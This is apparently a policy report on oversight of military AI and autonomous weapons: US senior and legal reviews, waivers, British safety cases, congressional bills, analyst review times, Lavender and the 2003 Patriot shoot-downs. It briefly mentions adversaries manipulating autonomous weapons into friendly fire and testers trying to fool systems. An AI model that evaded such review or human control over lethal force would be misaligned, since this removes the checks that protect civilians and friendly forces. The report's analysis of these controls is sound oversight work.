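Programmes also often blame testing for delays that began elsewhere. According to GAO, testing tends to reveal trouble that overoptimistic plans had already caused. GAO found that 79 major American weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Ninety days of testing is about 2% of that time, but a much larger share of the time it takes to update a drone's software, so systems that are updated quickly most need testers alongside the developers from the start. An army with only ten days for testing could check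 the abort function, try to fool the system and test the weapon in the terrain where it will be used first. It could keep the weapon out of other terrain until it has been tested there.

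## Approving a system: senior review, legal review and safety cases

Testers can show that a loitering weapon wrongly attacks fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles it passes, but they can't settle whether 1% is good enough. Somebody has to decide that by considering which targets the weapon would destroy and where the army wants to use it. A weapon may go through three kinds of approval. In a *senior review*, a few high-ranking officials approve the weapon or refuse it. In a *legal review*, lawyers check whether a force could use it lawfully. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a named person accepts or rejects it.

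| | Who decides | On what evidence | When | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review (United States) | Three top defence officials | Designs and test plans, later test results | Before formal development and before fielding | Waiver for urgent military need |
| Legal review | The state's own lawyers | How the weapon works, its tested effects, its intended use | From early study to adoption | None in the treaty |
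| Safety case | A named officer who answers for the risk | An argument linking tests, training and data to a stated use | Before use and after significant changes | The officer can accept a gap, on the record |

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

Every American autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it fits one of four exemptions. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous operation. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as Phalanx does, and those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both kinds of supervised weapon may attack only objects, not people. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a device that disables a drone's electronics.

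Programmes largely classify their own weapons. Purchasing rules should make them record why a weapon is exempt from review, and a working group of officials advises on doubtful cases, but only when a service or agency asks. This leaves room for mistakes with weapons like Anduril's Altius, whose category depends on how crews use it. A semi-autonomous weapon needs review if a software update gives it a mode intended for autonomous attack, even if the hardware is unchanged.

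A weapon that isn't exempt goes to three officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that:

- the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment;
- the weapon will finish its attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator;
- the design and the planned way of using it account for risks to things that aren't targets;
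- the design keeps failures rare and limits their consequences;
- plans exist for realistic tests and for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The weapon returns for review before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering among the reviewers. The officials now need evidence, rather than plans, that crews can use the weapon with proper judgment, that they understand its controls and limits, and that the security measures work. Tests must have measured its reliability against a realistic enemy and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A prototype needs this approval for use in a real war but not in an exercise.

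The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for tests to a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended attack, which is reasonable. But officials can approve a weapon without stating what error rate they accepted, and then nobody can tell later whether the weapon has become worse since they approved it. Writing a maximum error rate and a list of tested conditions into each approval would take very little work.

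Any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence for a waiver in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require a review afterwards. A waiver lifts the senior review and its criteria, but other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review. The weapon is therefore still tested, but senior officials don't check whether the results were good enough. A waiver that expired after six months would still allow fast emergency purchases but stop them from becoming permanent without that check.

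The directive also doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers. Congress added that requirement in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which makes the Pentagon notify the defence committees. Notification doesn't block a waiver, but it gives legislators a chance to ask what urgent need justified it.

The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Without a count of approvals, refusals and redesigns, outsiders cannot estimate how many mistakes the review catches or how many months it adds.

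### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 5 (NSPM-11) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on September 3. It also requires annual reviews, DefenseScoop reports, which make sense when the software changes this fast. The worry is what the Pentagon might remove from the directive, because the memorandum's stated aims include removing barriers to rapid deployment and adapting commercial and open-source AI.

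A week later Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent the defence secretary six questions and asked for answers by June 26. They cover:

- how the new text will prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that starts with a recommendation from decision-support software;
- whether the Pentagon has assessed if adversaries want to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine American access to allied territory;
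- how it balances rapid adoption against enemy manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths;
- what protects civilians in host countries;
- whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory;
- which staff work on reducing civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's new organisation for such weapons, has any of its own.

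The questions about manipulation address a harm that error rates don't measure. An enemy that tricks an American drone into killing villagers near an allied airfield might get the airfield closed, which could hurt the United States far more than losing the drone. The tests most likely to reveal such tricks take time and scarce specialists, so they are tempting to cut.

The Pentagon could speed up reviews without dropping any criteria, for instance by requiring the three officials to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete file. No new version of the directive appears to be public yet. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so the committees may learn of a new version before the public does.

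### Legal review of software that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states in the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Each state chooses who decides and how, and doesn't have to publish the result. Article 36 has no exception for urgent need.

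The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews anyway. They cover new purchases and modifications of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a homing missile that does not need senior review still needs a legal review.

Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Firing tests give a fairly stable answer to the last question for an artillery shell, but the answer for the loitering weapon changes with the light and traffic. The law also sets no maximum error rate, so a useful review approves the weapon for a specific use, such as fifteen-minute searches of desert roads in daylight. The commander then has to stay within those conditions.

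Software updates are harder to deal with. If a supplier releases a version every month and a full legal review takes six weeks, the lawyers fall further behind with each release. They could look only at changes that seem significant, but small changes add up. Suppose the loitering weapon starts with a true error rate of 0.5%, and each update makes the rate a fifth worse. After four updates it is

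$$0.5\% \times 1.2^{4} \approx 1.04\%$$

which is over the 1% limit, although no single update did much. A few hundred trials couldn't even distinguish 0.5% from 0.6%. Lawyers should therefore compare each version with the one they approved, and not with the one before it.

The directive rightly judges changes to an approved weapon against its original approval. It requires a new senior review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the weapon falls outside that approval. It doesn't say how large a difference counts as substantial, so the programme has room to decide that its own update is minor.

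Lawyers can approve a range of behaviour in advance, such as an error rate below 1% in named conditions. Testers then check each version, which goes back to the lawyers only if it falls outside the range or the army wants to use it somewhere new. This fails for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because there is no finished version to check. The army would have to freeze the model between releases, so the weapon would adapt more slowly to a new decoy.

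Whether software that only ranks targets is a "means or method of warfare" is also disputed. A database that stores reports seems to fall outside that term. But if a headquarters strikes the targets the software ranks highest, the software is arguably part of its method of warfare, and the headquarters' lawyers would be wise to review it.

### Safety cases and Britain's JSP 936

JSP 936, Britain's rules for dependable AI in defence, covers all AI from office software to weapons, so nobody has to decide whether a program is a weapon before the rules apply. Each major part of the Ministry of Defence appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation follows the rules, and more serious risks go to more senior people. Where failure could hurt someone, British defence organisations normally set out the evidence that the system is safe in a safety case.

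The image-recognition tool shows what a safety case adds to a test report. Suppose the ministry will accept at most two wrongly identified vehicles a day on its target list. The team has to break that claim into parts and support each one:

1. In daylight pictures of desert and farmland, the tool wrongly flags no more than 2% of other vehicles. The evidence is the test on unseen pictures.
2. Analysts catch nearly all of those false alarms before they reach the list. The evidence would have to be a trial with real analysts working at normal speed.
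3. Nobody uses the tool at night. The evidence might be a software lock and proof that it works.

The tool raises 198 false alarms a day, so analysts must catch 99% of them to let no more than two through. The original test did not measure what share analysts catch. At the stricter setting, the tool raises about 50 false alarms a day, and catching 96% is enough. An officer reading the safety case can see that the claim depends mostly on the analysts, and can either ask for the trial or choose the stricter setting. A report that gave only the tool's error rates would not show this dependence.

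Britain has also seen a safety case fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who produced the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazards that destroyed it. The Nimrod had no AI, but people could easily make the same mistake with a recognition tool that everybody already likes. An independent reviewer assigned to find flaws in the safety case would help, but this would require more specialists.

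Naming an officer to sign the safety case helps only if that officer can refuse. If the officer's career depends on delivering the system on time, the signature mostly shows whom to blame afterwards. In an emergency, the officer can accept a safety case with gaps, much as the deputy secretary can grant a waiver. Unlike a waiver, the safety case records the gaps, so the army knows what it still has to test.

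### The GAO study of responsible AI

The Pentagon has principles for the software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. A May 2021 memorandum set out six responsible AI tenets, whose subjects include oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO study of October 2026, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

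GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and help commanders make decisions. NPR reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that none of those four projects' requirements matched the tenets. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, and the other seven said somebody would.

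Every organisation had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to, according to EconoTimes. Some projects were at an early stage. GAO warned that the ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. The survey also measured process rather than errors, so a project that ignored the tenets might still have a low error rate.

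The findings about the people who should be helping these projects are more worrying. The Responsible AI Division has filled only three of its ten posts, and the office it belongs to has moved down the hierarchy. GAO notes that the Pentagon's chief AI officer reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The council where different parts of the department discuss responsible AI didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four organisations told the auditors that collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during that time. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished.

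GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's responsibilities and how often it should meet, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22. Filling seven posts would cost very little by Pentagon standards, but advisers cannot make a project manager follow the tenets.

### Extending reviews to decision-support systems

The oversight that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want for decision-support systems would close a gap in the rules for the image-recognition tool. Under current American rules, a unit could first use the tool's flags to direct analysts' attention and later copy them straight into a target list without senior review. Each false alarm could then do far more harm, even though the software and its error rates had not changed.

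Senate proposals in 2026 focused mostly on human authority. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force. That principle applies to more than autonomous weapons, but it isn't the same as reviewing a system, because a commander can hold full authority over a strike and still rely on software whose error rate nobody has checked. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) concludes that important gaps remain in how Congress would protect civilians. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged legislators to include robust safeguards for AI-enabled military capabilities in the fiscal 2027 bill.

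On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of that bill, based on the committee's June 16 draft and the version the House passed on July 22. Both chambers published versions that day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House and Senate still have to pass identical texts, and the president has to sign the bill. The June draft's rules on AI weapons will bind the Pentagon only if the negotiators kept them.

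The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has several sections on testing, which any approval depends on. One concerns the availability of the operational test office's annual reports, which matters because the office has taken its public reports offline. Others cover regional test hubs and an alternative testing route for certain programmes. A separate section sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Better test results would help reviewers but wouldn't require anyone to submit a target-ranking program for review.

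The main objection to wider reviews is that they would slow down ordinary software. The Pentagon has reported 378 uses of AI, which its officials say is probably an undercount. If each were updated monthly and every update needed senior approval, reviewers would have more than 4,500 files to read a year, or about 18 every working day. They would either delay the updates or sign without reading. A program that schedules truck repairs doesn't need that level of review, and delaying a security patch for it could do real harm.

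A narrower rule would avoid most of this. It could cover only software whose output helps decide whom or what to attack, or estimates how many civilians an attack would harm. If 20 of the 378 uses met that test and each changed significantly twice a year, the rule would require 40 reviews a year. A board below the top three officials could handle them, and routine updates could go ahead after passing the stored tests. The approval should also name the permitted use, so that a unit has to get new approval before using an analyst's search tool to find targets.

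The rule shouldn't depend on whether the software counts as AI. A review that covered only AI would have missed the old target database behind the Minab strike.

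## Choosing which decisions people must make, and how much time they get

Once an army has approval to use a system, somebody still has to decide on each attack. People can catch an error only if the rules give them a decision to make and enough time to make it.

### Four ways to share the decision

A person can select each target. An analyst searches the pictures, finds a missile launcher and sends a weapon after it. The analyst could catch almost any error visible in the picture and find launchers that software would have missed. This is the slowest arrangement. In the running example, analysts working alone find 10 launchers a day, while the image-recognition tool finds 90.

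A person can instead approve the machine's selection. The tool flags a vehicle, and nothing happens until an analyst agrees. The analyst can reject false alarms but never sees the 10 launchers a day that the tool misses. The army loses the time the check takes, plus any wait for a free analyst. The delay can be short because the analyst only has to authorise the target, not steer the weapon.

Under supervision, the weapon attacks unless an operator stops it. This adds almost no delay, but the operator can catch only errors that are obvious within seconds, and only while the radio link works. Supervision is better at limiting repeated mistakes than at preventing the first one, because an operator who reacts too late to stop an attack on one bus may still stop an attack on the next.

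Finally, a commander can set limits on area, time and targets, launch the weapon and make no further decisions. The commander can catch only problems that are visible before launch, such as a market beside the road. This option takes some planning but no time during the attack, and it still works when communications are jammed.

People often say a human is "in the loop" both when a person selects the target and when a person only approves a target that software flagged. Directive 3000.09 also treats the two alike, since a weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if software suggested the target. But an analyst who only approves flags will never notice launchers the tool missed, so an army that relies on approval needs another way to look for them.

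### Judgment or control

The American standard, *appropriate levels of human judgment*, has no fixed definition. The US government has said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander might meet the standard by deciding when, where and why to launch. The argument for this flexibility is that a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would be useless for a gun defending a ship. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology.

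Many other states and campaigners prefer *meaningful human control*, under which people must understand and be able to direct each use of force. They want a person to make the moral and legal judgment about an attack and to answer for it. In a 2021 study of air-defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts concluded that operators need to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around the target and be able to question the system's output. DiNapoli argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control.

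Suppose a loitering weapon searches a desert road for fifteen minutes without a radio link. A commander who picked that road because it had little traffic has probably exercised appropriate judgment. The weapon fails a strict reading of meaningful human control, because nobody can direct the attack when it happens, but it passes a looser reading that counts tight limits on time and place as a form of control. Meaningful human control is therefore the more demanding standard, though how much more demanding depends on who is interpreting it.

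Allies haven't agreed on a formula either. The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, lists three different formulas among Australia's coalition partners and says Australia hasn't yet chosen its own operational standard.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That overstates the requirement, because the directive lets senior officials approve weapons that select and engage targets with no further human action. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, was more candid at a government symposium. He said of always having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible ..." (The Washington Times, 2024).

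### What the Senate draft would add

The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The bill would write the directive's standard into law without defining "appropriate".

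The draft is more specific about equipment. Liang reports that it would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and end an attack. Systems would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

Supervision and a stop function can prevent a death if the communications link works and the operator acts quickly enough. Records can't prevent the first mistaken strike, but they can help investigators learn why the software selected that target. They would be more useful if they also showed how long each reviewer looked at each target, which software can easily log. Senator Schiff's HALO Act comes closer to this because it would also require records of operators' actions.

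The committee also took large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Wilbanks and Chappell think this bill comes closest to defining meaningful control, because it would require training and design features that help commanders and operators understand the situation in which they use a weapon. But they point out that none of the Senate bills specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs. An army could therefore comply with any of them and still give its reviewers only 20 seconds.

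The House version is less detailed but broader in one way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants the directive revised to cover software that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force. That would include tools that only rank targets, where much of the choosing now happens. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank called it a "big change".

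Schiff's bill would also make a designated commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to choosing the target. Accountability gives that officer a good reason to insist on proper checks. But the bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon system. Read literally, that could be a general who is accountable for hundreds of strikes a day without reviewing any of them. It would be better to also hold the person who approved each target accountable.

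### The reported change to US targeting rules

A Bloomberg article of June 25, 2026, based on internal documents, was the source of reports that summer that the Pentagon had secretly changed its targeting rules to give AI a larger role. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

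Later accounts disagree about whether this has already changed who starts an attack. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, says the doctrine moves people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), which also relays the Bloomberg report, says people initiate action under current rules and describes a possible future move to systems in which AI does so under human control. Sputnik is Russian state media and has no obvious reason to understate the change, so its version is probably closer to the original.

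The Pentagon hasn't released the new text, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Changing the doctrine wouldn't by itself exempt autonomous weapons from senior review. Software that proposes strikes needs no such review, so AI could take a larger role in proposing them without anyone outside the Pentagon noticing.

The new doctrine reportedly says that the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals may force the United States to use fully autonomous systems. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told the military news site Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement. Such a weapon would be very fast, but it would also shoot civilians such as farmers, so a rival's decision to build one is a weak reason to copy it.

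### How much work the checks take

Human Rights Watch recommends that the military never rely solely on automated recommendations, which implies that a person should review every target that software generates. The invented image-recognition tool raises 288 flags a day at its original setting and about 130 at the stricter one. Suppose, as before, that launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and leave at random.

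| Time per flag | Work for 288 flags | Work for 130 flags | Launchers that leave during the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 hours | 22 hours | 28% |
| 20 seconds | 96 minutes | 43 minutes | 1% |
| 5 seconds | 24 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.3% |

Spending ten minutes on each flag would keep six analysts busy for an eight-hour day. Six is a minimum, because flags don't arrive evenly. If 40 arrive in an hour, six analysts can check only 36, and the other four have to wait. A drone that keeps watching each flagged vehicle would avoid most of the losses in the last column, but the army may not have enough drones.

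If each flag took 20 seconds, one analyst could review them all in a morning. That would save so much time that commanders under pressure will be tempted by it. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

A compromise is for analysts to look briefly at every flag and study only the ones they don't reject. Suppose a 20-second look removes half of the 198 false alarms but also wrongly rejects 5% of the 90 launchers. About 185 flags are left for a ten-minute check, and total review time falls from 48 hours to about 32. The army needs two fewer analysts a day but misses four or five launchers.

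### Lavender

The best-known report of very short reviews concerns Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, with an error rate of about 10%. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

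That check might catch a woman the software flagged by mistake, but it would miss a man who had been given a militant's old phone. Most people wrongly flagged in a search for male fighters are likely to be men.

The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The magazine's sources were anonymous, and the military published no figures that would settle the matter. The two accounts conflict on what the software does, but they conflict less on the reviews, because officers in a hurry can skip an independent examination that the rules require.

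If the figures are right, a shortage of staff is a poor reason to spend only 20 seconds on each person. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in eight working days. Even ten minutes may be far too little to establish whether someone is a militant, especially if the analyst sees only the data that the software used.

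### Is five seconds enough?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the minimum if a mission required it, but Congress would have to be told. Defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. In one of its sources, a 2017 laboratory study of automated driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter, participants watched short clips of traffic and then reconstructed where the cars were. Their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. Remembering where cars were is also much easier than deciding whether a truck under netting is a missile launcher,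 particularly when an enemy has arranged the netting to mislead.

ARI's own account of a 2003 shootdown suggests that the proposed five-second minimum is too short. ARI says that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, and that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless in so little time. It accepts that five seconds is a lower bound and doesn't guarantee real oversight.

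Five seconds can still be useful at the end of a longer review. An operator who has watched a launcher for ten minutes can use them to confirm that it is the same vehicle and that no bus has pulled up beside it, but someone seeing the picture for the first time can't do much more than press a button.

The law would also have to specify what happens if the operator does nothing. If the weapon waits, the rule in effect requires human approval. If it attacks when the five seconds run out, a distracted operator has in effect approved the attack. ARI wants human approval to be the default, so the weapon should wait.

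The better argument for the proposal is that a statutory minimum would require someone to justify leaving people out of a decision and to tell Congress. The delay would make the army only very slightly less effective against launchers, as the table shows, but a weapon that had lost its radio link would need a waiver. If commanders issued waivers for every mission with jamming, waivers could easily become routine.

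Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act relies more on evidence. According to Wilbanks and Chappell, it would require proof that AI systems that use force err no more often than trained operators. Responsible Statecraft reports that the defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances". Comparing error rates is a sounder test than counting seconds, provided testers measure them in the conditions where the army will use the weapon.

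### Why missile defence is the hard case

Suppose a missile flies towards a warship at 300 metres a second and the ship's gun can first hit it at 1,500 metres. The missile arrives five seconds later, so waiting five seconds for approval would leave the gun no time to fire. Any useful rule has to let this gun fire without approval.

Adding a human step doesn't always prevent mistakes. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that an attack would require a deliberate action. According to ARI, a tactical director later ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. That order automatically triggered the attack on the US Navy F/A-18. The director either didn't know this would happen or had forgotten.

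A ship's crew has more time to make decisions about its anti-missile gun before a missile appears than after. They can decide in advance when to switch the gun to automatic, which directions it may fire in and where friendly aircraft may fly. If the captain uses automatic mode only when an attack is likely and keeps friendly aircraft out of the firing area, the gun will have far fewer chances to hit them. However, the aircraft may have to take longer routes, and a surprise attack could come while the gun still requires human permission to fire.

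Whether a defensive system may fire without a human decision should depend on how much time the crew has, not on whether the system is called "defensive". A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to arrive if radar detects it five kilometres away. The crew could spend 20 seconds checking that it isn't a friendly drone and still have 80 left to shoot it down.

### Setting review time by the harm of a mistake

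A single minimum review time will be too long for a warship under attack and too short for a strike on a building in a town. Coons and Reed's bill would sort AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need to limit risks to life, and a military could set review times in the same way.

Suppose 48 of the tool's 288 daily flags are near houses. Analysts spend ten minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the rest, and may take longer whenever a picture is unclear. Without extra time for unclear pictures, this takes 12 hours of work a day, compared with 48 if every flag got ten minutes, so the army needs one and a half analysts instead of six. It also accepts a greater risk of error on open roads, where a bus may still be full of people, so one minute is defensible only if trials show that analysts can recognise a bus in that time.

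A serious weakness of this method is that someone has to estimate the harm before the review, often from the same records the review should question. The school in Minab was listed in the target database as a military site, so a system that relied on the database could have assigned it a short review.

Armies can avoid some of this by also considering what they would lose by waiting. A building will still be there tomorrow, so it should get a long review whatever its label in the database. The shortest reviews should be only for targets that are about to fire or escape, and only when the army has good reason to think few civilians are nearby.

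## Making human checks catch machine errors

A reviewer with ten minutes for each flag can still approve a wrong one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission, such as approving a flag that labels a bus a missile launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher because the software didn't flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*.

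### How much depends on the reviewer

The hypothetical image-recognition tool raises 288 flags a day, of which 90 are launchers and 198 are false alarms. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the launchers, or four or five a day. The quality of the target list then depends on the share of false alarms the reviewer catches:

| Share of false alarms caught | False alarms left | Launchers left | Share of the list that is right |
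|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 198 | 90 | 31% |
| 50% | 99 | about 86 | 46% |
| 90% | about 20 | about 86 | 81% |
| 99% | about 2 | about 86 | 98% |

Any of these reviewers would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every target, but only one who catches 99% of errors meets the ministry's limit of two wrongly identified vehicles a day. An army that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch doesn't know which row of the table applies to them.

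Reviewers may also get worse as the software gets better. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of earlier research, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose a new version of the tool cuts false alarms from about 200 a day to 20, but reviewers relax and catch half of them instead of 90%. The number of wrong vehicles reaching the list each day then falls only by half, from about 20 to 10.

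### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the narrow job of stopping ballistic missiles, though they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A crew that hesitates over one may lose its radar.

In the early hours of March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment had seemed normal to the aircrew. The battery was operating autonomously, which FlightGlobal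 links to the state of its communications equipment. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. US Central Command concluded that they had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Keeping Patriot launchers on standby did not prevent a battery from shooting down a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired as soon as the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready". The interceptor has its own seeker, which switches on near the end of the flight. With no missile to hit, it homed in on the F/A-18.

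An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had put less experienced people in Patriot crews and given them less training. Instructors rewarded crews for completing set drills, not for working out whether the system was right. In a 1992 paper, which the Army ignored, Hawley had warned about the dangers of relying on automatic mode.

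The Defense Science Board (2005) found three shortfalls. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software. That software suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute to the board a finding that operators had no way to question the sensors, but the board's public summary doesn't contain it and the full report is classified.

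Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, which explains much of what happened. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, but that was only about one shoot-down for every 20,000 coalition flights. A crew could have watched the software handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and reasonably concluded that it was reliable, even though 18% of its decisions to fire were wrong.

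A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody should expect people to stay alert that way. Operators who only monitor a system lose track of what is happening and take longer to step in when something goes wrong.

Taking the decision to fire away from the crews also weakened missile defence. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Until then, the batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted at least eight successes. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles after the restriction was imposed.

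### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The US Navy took a different approach with Aegis, the highly automated combat system on many of its warships. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's handling of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's handling of Aegis as biased towards the human. They attribute the difference to the services' training, doctrine, procedures and certification, and conclude that two organisations can use similar technology in very different ways.

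The Navy's approach can also fail. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, almost 100 times as many as died in the two Patriot shoot-downs together. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment.

A few accidents can't show which approach is safer, especially since the two systems have different missions. But they do show that teaching crews to be more suspicious of software in general would be a poor remedy, because the Patriot crews needed to doubt their system while the *Vincennes* crew needed to believe its own. Crews need to learn which situations make their own system unreliable, such as a sky full of friendly aircraft.

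### Experiments on following a machine's advice

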